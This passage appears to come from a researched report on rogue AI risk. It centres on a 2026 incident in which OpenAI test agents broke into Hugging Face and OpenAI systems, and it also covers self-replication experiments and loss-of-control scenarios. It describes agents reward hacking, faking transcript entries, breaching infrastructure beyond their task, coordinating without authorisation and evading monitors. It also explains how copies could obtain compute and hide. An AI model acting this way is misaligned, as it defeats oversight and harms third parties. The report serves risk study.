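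Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in, then announced it on 16 July, before anyone had identified the attacker. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system acting "end to end". The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, got in touch to find out whether the attack had affected its data. An alert about OpenAI's internal network on 19 July led it to evidence, on 20 July, that its own agents were involved, and it said so publicly on 21 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI,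 independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI did not know of its agents' involvement for a week.

### What the agents were trying to get

METR found that most of the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for information on how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym research paper and concluded that an automatic scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they looked for a way to fool it.

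OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents could have had full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

METR used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most gave several reasons. Ninety-seven were seeking access to the scorer or information about it, 89 were seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 had a broader interest in credentials and shared infrastructure, and 21 were trying to help other agents. For about 60 percent, the main reason was to get information about the scorer. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. OpenAI gives more weight to agents' search for solutions online, although it agrees that most already had the flag.

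Many agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions to make their solutions look legitimate to the scorer. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contain faked entries, all of them small and obvious tests. The agents wrote a lot about getting past automatic checks and very little about deceiving people. But human investigators rely on the same transcripts, so a method for fooling a scorer could also mislead them.

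These motives only partly fit the thesis of instrumental convergence. The thesis predicts the interest in credentials with no immediate use, since access is useful for almost any goal. Self-preservation was much weaker. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs or fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Coordinating agents recruited volunteers whose computing budget was nearly used up, or who had seen the flag too early and expected the scorer to disqualify them. These volunteers had little to lose, so their cases don't show that they would have given up a real chance of passing. Bostrom had already suggested that software that exists in many copies might not care much about any one copy.

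### The causes OpenAI named

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to four patterns. One is reward hacking, which training had reinforced. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of cheating had become more common as the run went on.

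Another cause was that agents persisted on tasks they could not solve. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to end up on the board. These figures suggest that agents turned to the board when they ran out of legitimate methods. Part of the effect may be that agents with solvable tasks finish early and have less time to explore.

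OpenAI also reported unauthorised communication. It trains its models to hand work to other agents through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to settings where the tool was switched off. In rare cases during training, agents found their own channels and the training process rewarded the result. The more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common over the same training run.

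Finally, agents adopted goals from one another. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and carried on, although no person had authorised it to. METR reports that a researcher suggested training in teamwork had led agents to treat such messages as instructions, but METR did not investigate this.

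OpenAI based this explanation on a review of its past records, which shows that the bad habits grew during training but does not prove that they caused the attack. The evidence that the setting mattered is firmer. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, adding the instructions and surrounding software of its public products could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also concluded that its monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It was not running this monitoring on the original tests, but has since extended it to them.

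### Agents that objected

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few acted on it. METR describes one that identified the activity as malicious and stayed out. OpenAI quotes others, including one that called the hacking "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Some objected only to particular methods. For example, two agents were probably taking part in a large hacking operation when one asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. The other vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent obeyed.

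Such objections rarely changed what the agents did. One agent wrote that the break-in was outside the intended scope, then argued for continuing because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some thought it was not their job, or saw no obvious way to do it. Others raised the alarm on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

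So the models had learned something about limits, but they stopped acting on it when other agents kept going. This gives little support to the hope that one agent in a large group will report the others, though nobody had given these agents a reporting channel or told them to use one.

### What OpenAI let outsiders examine

Two METR staff members and the Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between late July and mid-August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which it said were unredacted, and twice invited them back to look at more data. METR praises this openness. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

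OpenAI also limited what METR could examine and publish. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster. The agreement covered seven questions about what the agents did and why. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how well the safeguards worked, and how OpenAI had handled the affair. OpenAI allowed METR to print no more than 30 excerpts of the agents' original reasoning. It could also strike out any non-public information, and it removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. METR states that it lost nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise in its report.

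The end date matters most for cover-ups. METR found no agent that had managed to rewrite its transcript by 13 July, but agents gained far more control over OpenAI's systems in the following week, and METR cannot rule out that one succeeded then.

Another weakness is that METR left most of the reading to AI agents, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. METR noticed that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and in one case played down an obviously deceptive act. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying to its investigators, but doubts that they would have noticed. The findings about motive are therefore less secure than the basic facts of the break-in, which Hugging Face and OpenAI also reconstructed from their own systems.

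Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. But METR reports that OpenAI told each agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that the agent would fail otherwise.

### What other developers found

Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs, six of which led to break-ins at three real organisations. The earliest dated from April. In each case, the model was told it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was untrue because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that hosted the tests, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

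The three models involved behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, and continued. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 worked out that publishing a booby-trapped software package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems ran the package before the public registry removed it about an hour later.
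- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

The unreleased model was the newest, which might mean that newer models handle such situations better, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. Anthropic found no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own", and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. "Operational failure" describes the false instructions better than it describes the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which carried on after it had recognised the truth.

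Two more companies reported break-ins during tests that Irregular ran. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. According to press reports quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May and stopped each time after determining that the company was real. Google knew by July but said nothing publicly until a newspaper asked in September. It argued that the break-ins had done no harm. If other developers take the same view, the public record is incomplete.

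In late July, agents being tested by the British government's AI Security Institute took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 cases across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. The institute had deliberately given them internet access for the challenges. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented a second person to vouch for it. The agents' attempts against real people and organisations failed, and the institute knows of no harm.

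All these agents had been told to hack something, so it is less surprising that they hacked the wrong thing. Willison's list also includes agents that had no such orders. OpenAI agents in training for what was apparently a web research task spent weeks swapping thousands of messages on little-used public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later found that OpenAI agents had edited its pages and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool that it hosts. Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website, according to *The New York Times*. These acts did little damage, but they show that agents also act unprompted outside hacking tests.

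METR has counted 44 incidents, though any such total depends on how serious an event must be to qualify.

### Did the agents "go rogue"?

OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot" and says the attack showed that capable agents without proper safeguards can get round technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, also calls it a warning shot. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra puts the incident more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, because so many agents cooperated for so long on such ambitious cheating. This estimate is an impression rather than a calculation. More concretely, Cotra worries that the next group of agents might try to hide from people. These agents hardly tried, although they probably could have hidden.

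The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the break-in as a sign of possible loss of control. It cites unauthorised acquisition of resources and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps pursuing a goal it learned in training in situations where doing so causes harm.

Sceptics compare the July agents to the military computer in the 1983 film *WarGames*, which nearly starts a nuclear war while trying to win what it treats as a game. The computer's makers gave it an objective without adequate limits and connected it to real weapons. It has no ambitions and has not rebelled. Sceptics argue that the July agents were likewise ordinary software pursuing an objective with poorly set limits, that "rogue" is a misleading word for them, and that the remedy is better engineering.

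The comparison suits Anthropic's incidents well, because its models had been told that the real world was a game. It suits OpenAI's less well, because the instructions set a limit and many agents wrote that they were crossing it. A sceptic can reply that the limit existed only in words, while training had rewarded results however the agents got them. That is probably what happened, but the argument for taking AI seriously as a threat starts from the same point, that training can produce a system that in effect pursues something other than what its instructions say. The two sides disagree less about the events than about whether to call such a system a threat.

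The July agents would count as rogue AI, as defined earlier, only if they were both undirected and hard to stop. Nobody entitled to direct them had ordered the attack, but they were hard to stop only while nobody at OpenAI was watching. Hugging Face locked them out within about two days of the main break-in, and OpenAI began ending the tests soon after its own alert. The harm was far too small to have national consequences, which puts the incident in deviation, the lowest of Apollo Research's three bands.

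The incident is strong evidence of capability. The agents found new flaws, shared them among hundreds of separate runs and got deep into a professionally defended company in a weekend. They did so under favourable conditions, with large computing budgets, few safeguards and nobody watching. Someone who wanted to misuse a similar model could recreate most of those conditions.

The evidence for lasting goals is much weaker. Parts of the project outlived the agents that began it. The founder of the message board left its notes to a successor, and on 19 July agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. But files and trained habits can explain this continuity even if no agent had a long-term plan. Nearly everything the agents sought was connected to the test. The coordinator that had sent out hundreds of assignments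 hoped that Hugging Face's servers were connected to its practice target, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection.

An experiment could test whether the same research model would still gather credentials and seek out other agents during a long task with no score to maximize. METR could not run any experiment on that model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to its weights.

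## What would an AI system need to keep operating outside human control?

To keep operating outside human control, an AI system would need its own model weights or lasting access to them, compute to run on, and a way to pay for that compute or get it free. It would also have to hide well enough to avoid being shut down, and recover when people found and removed some of its copies. The July agents met very few of these requirements. They ran on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense, so OpenAI could stop them by ending its tests.

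### The weights

An agent that runs on a commercial model normally sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, without holding a copy of the model's weights. To run anywhere else, it would have to take the weights from the developer. According to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), the largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Files of that size are slow to copy, so a developer can do a lot to prevent theft by guarding the few servers that hold them and limiting how much data can leave.

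Such precautions are useless for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and nobody can recall them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025. If the gap stays that small, a model similar to a dangerous closed one will be public within a year, even if the closed model's weights are kept secure.

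A system could also stay on the AI company's own computers. After METR's investigation of the July attack, Ajeya Cotra described agents that keep a hidden operation going inside the company, bring later and more capable models into it, and tamper with the company's monitoring. Platformer quotes Cotra as expecting the most advanced agents to be capable of setting up such an operation within six months. The operation would not need to steal weights or earn income, because the company would unknowingly supply everything. But it would last only as long as nobody noticed, and a company that can account for every job on its computers should find it.

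### Compute and money

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system rents its compute and that each copy needs eight accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, at $2 an hour each. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the system would have to earn about $140,000 to run one copy, or about $14 million to run 100.

That price is out of date. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian article on the rental market, reports that the price of renting Nvidia's H100 chip for an hour rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August. The cloud company Nebius has charged $4.50 since 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At $4.50, the 100 copies cost $31.5 million a year.

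Chips have become more expensive to rent, but a copy may need fewer of them as developers build smaller models with the same abilities. The table shows the effect of both changes.

| Accelerators per copy | Hourly price of each | One copy for a year | 100 copies for a year | What each copy must earn per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $2.00 | $140,000 | $14.0 million | $16.00 |
| 8 | $4.50 | $315,000 | $31.5 million | $36.00 |
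| 4 | $4.50 | $158,000 | $15.8 million | $18.00 |
| 1 | $4.50 | $39,000 | $3.9 million | $4.50 |
| 1 | $2.00 | $17,500 | $1.75 million | $2.00 |

The bottom rows are plausible for a weaker system. In tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in California, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, running on a single older-generation accelerator, copied itself to another machine in a third of attempts.

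The hourly figure matters more than the total because each copy only has to cover its own rent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) treats an agent as independent of a human sponsor once its expected revenue covers the cost of running the model, storage and other services. A copy that costs $36 an hour to run, day and night, would need fairly well-paid work. At $4.50 an hour, poorly paid odd jobs could be enough, although thousands of copies offering the same service would drive down its price.

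Banks and cloud companies are well placed to interrupt this because they check customers' identities and can freeze accounts. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud compute. However, a human accomplice could pass these checks for the system. Anthony Aguirre, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, suggests that a system might also run on hardware whose owners pay the bill without knowing the system is there.

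A system that hijacks computers needs much less income. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype virus from researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere. It uses an AI model to break into a computer, then runs the model on that computer's own processors to work out how to infect the next one. Because the virus runs on stolen computing power, freezing bank accounts would have no effect on it. The defences are ordinary computer security and owners who notice unauthorised programs running on their machines.

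### Hiding and recovering

Large models are hard to move between machines without being noticed. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, pointed out that a model of the kind Palisade tested would send about 100 gigabytes through a company's network each time it broke into a new machine. He doubts that it would get far against even a medium level of monitoring, according to remarks quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. His point applies less to small models on home devices, because the files are smaller and usually nobody is monitoring the traffic.

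Recovery depends on spreading copies widely enough that the system can lose some and keep operating. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes an agent that treats every host computer as disposable. Copies are also harder to remove when they are in different countries. In one Palisade run, an agent moved between computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and left a working copy in each, so any one of those governments would have needed help from the other three to remove them all.

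Whether such a system dies out depends on how fast it spreads and how fast defenders remove its copies. Suppose the number of infected devices doubles every three days when nothing slows the spread. One infected device would then become about a million in 60 days. To hold the number steady, defenders would have to remove half the copies every three days, and removing more than half would eventually wipe them out. Fixing the weakness that lets copies in is better than deleting them one by one, because it slows the spread and keeps cleaned devices from being infected again the same way. The spread also slows as easy targets run out.

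Defenders have stopped many ordinary worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, by fixing the particular security flaw each worm used. An AI worm might find another flaw. In an Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a model with only 9 billion parameters worked out how to run an AI model on eight of nine types of hardware.

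*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes an experiment on recovery. An agent has to keep a service running while an automated process regularly removes parts of it to free up resources, and the experimenters observe whether the agent responds by copying itself to other machines. The process is easier to withstand than a security team, because it only reclaims resources and does not search for copies it has missed.

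### Testing whether models can copy themselves

METR analysed this danger in 2024 under the name "rogue replication". In 2025 AISI turned the idea into RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of an AI system's ability to obtain model weights and compute, copy a model onto that compute and keep it there. The tests consist of separate tasks, such as passing a bank's identity check or buying computing time from a cloud provider.

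On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They did best at obtaining money and compute and worst at installing a copy and keeping access to it. AISI warns that the tasks are simplified, which may explain why models appeared better at obtaining compute here than in the assessment by Bengio and colleagues.

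Success rates on separate tasks also overstate an AI system's chance of completing the whole job. If each of four stages worked 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would work in about 13 percent of attempts. An agent that can try again after a failure would do better, unless the failure alerts someone.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, counts RepliBench as weak evidence that models cannot yet replicate on their own. It counts a study by Pan and colleagues, which used fewer but more complete scenarios, as weak evidence that they can. No model in either study overcame a realistic series of obstacles without help. Both studies date from 2025, however, and newer experiments have gone further.

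*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Palisade, May 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents attempted every step of self-replication in a test network. An agent had to find a flaw in a website, use it to get login details, and start a working copy of a model on the machine it had broken into. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. The best success rate a year earlier was 6 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*.

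The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves they installed Qwen, the open-weight model, with the same instructions. A misaligned agent that escaped this way would pass on its written goals but not the tendencies it got from training, so the new agents might behave quite differently from the original.

Palisade also published a simulator in which Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. It assumes an unlimited supply of targets as weak as those in the test, and Palisade describes the figure as an upper limit. The experimenters told the agents which machines to attack, but a real system would have to find poorly defended computers with powerful enough chips by itself.

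Zhou and Freeman tested whether an AI system could run without powerful chips. They split a version of Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it slowly. Separately, they planted an AI worm in a simulated network of eight machines set up to behave like Android devices. Using GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

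Smaller models completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, the success rate on the setup task rose from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, replied that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, Kurtzer objected that Anthropic's own software launched the worm, that the instructions told it to spread, and that the target machines asked for no password. The missing passwords are the most serious flaw, because much of what a real worm has to do is get into devices, and this experiment did not test that. A harder test would require passwords and have someone remove copies while the worm spread.

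Instructing a model to spread is a fair way to measure ability, but it means that none of these experiments shows a model deciding to replicate. Palisade's paper notes that agents have tried to copy themselves in controlled tests. AISI had found no evidence of models doing so spontaneously. However, a person could instruct a model to replicate.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how they used these models in their own work.

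METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges used to test what AI agents could do, including a challenge to hack METR's own infrastructure. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. This far exceeded what Bengio and colleagues had described in February, when they wrote that agents reliably failed on longer tasks. But the agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, which they would need in order to hide.

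METR collected real incidents from public documents, the companies' private reports and its own tests to judge whether agents would attempt anything harmful. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its limits and how much the agent had done to avoid detection. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken drastic action to gain long-term power.

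A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. If they had, as they do to a model's written reasoning, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR therefore thinks the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat, though this depends on models continuing to reason in readable text.

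METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

METR's findings depend heavily on "active investigation", which can begin only after somebody suspects a problem. OpenAI had launched the July agents itself, so they were not quite a rogue deployment, but it did not suspect them until Hugging Face had already shut them out. The findings also cover only four American companies. They do not apply to open-weight models that people have already downloaded, which no company is in a position to investigate.

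### Amodei's warning about the internet

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under common control). He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, in an essay that also called for slower AI development.

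Anthropic's CEO bases his argument on the Hugging Face attack. In passages quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he calls the agents a "fanatically devoted collective" and argues that a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He does not treat the attack as one company's failure, because milder incidents have happened elsewhere. He expects swarms to become capable enough soon, since capabilities are improving at an accelerating rate. In the essay, he worries about what a swarm could do but does not give a probability that one will do it.

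Many security specialists objected that the internet is too varied for anyone to take over. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University explains that the internet consists of many separate networks, joined by millions of routers from different manufacturers running different operating systems. No central switch controls them, and a flaw in one make of router does not help an attacker break into another. If any part fails, the rest of the network can keep working.

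This objection is strong against the word "entire" but weaker against the estimate of damage, because many organisations with different routers depend on the same few suppliers. In 2024 a single faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. An attacker who compromised a few widely used software providers could have a similar reach. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that an attack need not cover the whole internet to be a disaster.

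Others doubt that an AI swarm could get the compute it needs. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, says that an ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its devices, whereas an AI swarm has to keep running a model. Companies can monitor commercial models and cut off access to them, and attackers who use open models still need to pay for compute. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Hürriyet Daily News that few places can host today's most capable models.

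Anthropic's study of television boxes, a month later, was partly an answer to this. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

The study weakens the objection about compute, but for a less capable kind of system than the one in Amodei's essay. He has in mind a more capable successor to the July agents, and that successor would probably need data centres. The boxes in the study ran a model with 26 billion parameters. A model with 5 trillion would need about 190 times as much memory, or roughly 2,900 boxes, and splitting it among so many would make it even slower. For now, a model small enough to run on household devices is much less capable than the agents that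 broke into Hugging Face.

Anthropic suggests that small models might break into data centres and use the more powerful processors there to run larger open-weight models. But paying customers would notice missing capacity, and staff could switch the machines off, so the system would lose much of the protection it had on household devices.

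## How could AI systems harm a state or a society?

AI systems could harm a state or a society by attacking it or by gradually taking over the work that gives people influence over those who govern them. Most published scenarios describe an attack.

Apollo Research sorts loss of control into three increasingly severe degrees (deviation, bounded and strict), based on how much harm an event does and how hard the harm is to stop. In one example of deviation, an AI coding tool wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. The main example of strict loss of control is human extinction.

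Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who wrote Apollo's playbook, searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for loss-of-control scenarios. They found 40, but only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost.

| Outcome of the scenario | Estimated cost | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| An AI steals money and bribes people to approve its code | $3 billion | Bounded |
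| An email assistant makes Americans anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | Bounded |
| AI energy managers cause long blackouts | $2.3 trillion | Bounded |
| A military AI sets off a conflict between the United States and China | $5.5 trillion | Bounded |
| A security AI locks staff out of hospitals, ports and banks | $13.3 trillion | Bounded |
| An AI helps terrorists to cause a pandemic | $14.4 trillion | Bounded |
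| People shut down a web of automated companies that the economy depends on | $16.7 trillion | Bounded |
| An AI causes a pandemic itself | $120 trillion | Bounded |
| Humanity dies out (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion each | Strict |

None of the 12 scenarios is a deviation. Stix and colleagues infer from this that "loss of control" usually means something bigger than any AI incident so far. Another explanation is that people seldom write scenarios about small mishaps.

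The line between deviation and bounded loss of control comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011. The assessment counted an earthquake, a flood or a cyberattack on physical infrastructure as a national event if it caused at least $100 million in losses, and a cyberattack on data if it caused at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues took the higher threshold and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion. An AI-caused blackout that cost $500 million would therefore be a deviation on Apollo's scale, but a national event under the US government's threshold for physical infrastructure.

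The cost estimates are very rough. For the scenario with the security AI, Stix and colleagues estimated what Hurricanes Sandy and Maria would have cost if each had hit the whole United States, and got $1.28 trillion for one and $25.4 trillion for the other. In the costlier pandemic, they priced about 2.4 billion deaths at $50,000 each. At $250,000 each, the same pandemic would cost $600 trillion, more than their figure for extinction. They also used a single cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so a worm that did little damage but that nobody could remove from household devices would count as a deviation.

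### Attacks on infrastructure

To attack a power grid or a water supply from outside, an AI system would have to get into the operator's network, reach the computers that run the machinery, learn enough about them to do damage, and stop the staff from fixing the problem. The break-ins of 2026 showed that AI agents can already take the first step.

The later steps are harder. At Hugging Face the agents reached servers, code and login credentials, none of which controls a pump or a turbine. Staff who can run their equipment by hand can also limit how long a digital attack lasts. For this reason Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, recommend manual overrides and non-digital backups, such as paper. They warn that infrastructure often lacks these safeguards, either because of their cost or because operators trust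 their outer defences too much.

In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that hospitals, water plants and other organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies had human attackers in mind, but a network that a criminal with an AI tool can break into is probably also vulnerable to an AI agent acting alone.

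An AI system that its operators have already put in charge can do harm without breaking in. Two scenarios in the table, both by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, start this way. In one, organisations across many sectors adopt a security AI because it sharply reduces hacking. It comes to treat slow human administrators as a risk and locks them out, then responds to attempts to shut it down as if they were attacks. In the other, AI systems that manage energy demand impose longer and longer blackouts. When people respond by buying batteries, which have to be charged, the systems slow battery production, and some eventually block all human intervention. In both scenarios, the systems are still doing a version of the job their owners gave them and have no hostile aim.

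Both scenarios require many organisations to give AI systems wide authority without keeping a way to take it back. The security AI also has to survive in backups and firmware (the software built into hardware) after its owners disconnect it. An organisation could easily stop the sequence at its first step by letting the system recommend locking an account but requiring a person to lock it.

Robots would give an AI system a more direct way to do physical harm. In one RAND crisis exercise, players faced an AI that controlled robots and drones as well as water and power supplies. A RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It also suggests that existing good practice for such machines could reduce the danger if people applied it properly.

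### Weaknesses in cryptography

Operators rely on cryptography to check who is sending a command and whether a software update is genuine. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies named no algorithms and see no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies had expected the switch to those standards to take several years and now aim to complete it in the first half of 2027.

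Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other agencies said the threat was neither immediate nor widespread. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to journalist Alexander Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026).

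Earlier results had been less worrying. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The researchers were testing for this ability, so their findings are not evidence that a model would look for such weaknesses unprompted or exploit them. But a misaligned model with this ability might do more damage than one without it. An agent that could forge digital signatures would not need a different software flaw for every target, and one weakness might give it access to many unrelated systems at once. No one has said publicly whether these particular weaknesses would allow that.

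According to *The New York Times*, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies replied in their joint statement that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is true of human adversaries and equally true of a misaligned model that finds a weakness before its developers do.

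### Working from the inside

AI systems already work in places that a human saboteur would find hard to enter, including AI laboratories, government offices and armed forces. In a scenario from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI takes control of the data centre where its developer is training it and fakes its performance figures so its overseers don't notice. Meanwhile, it finds security flaws, then escapes and copies itself to data centres around the world.

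A misaligned system inside an AI company could have its most lasting effect by influencing how the company trains later models. Claude models showed some signs of this when they mislabelled transcripts to protect their successors' values. The set-up was artificial, but AI companies do use models to judge training data.

An AI system in a ministry could do harm without exceeding its permissions. Suppose a defence ministry uses an AI to summarise intelligence, and training has given it a tendency to protect its own role. It might leave out reports of its own errors and emphasise every sign that a rival state is automating faster. Every sentence in the summaries could be true, but after a year the minister would have a distorted picture of the system's reliability and the rival's progress, and would have increased the AI budget as a result.

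This route is difficult because the system has to keep its secret from colleagues, auditors and monitoring software for a long time. In May 2026 METR judged that agents were much weaker at stealth than at writing software. However, a system needs stealth only where someone is watching for misconduct. OpenAI took a week to notice what the July agents had done, although the agents hardly tried to hide it. Experts in a discussion published by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) worried that many AI companies still protect their models about as well as a university or a start-up would.

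### Recruiting people

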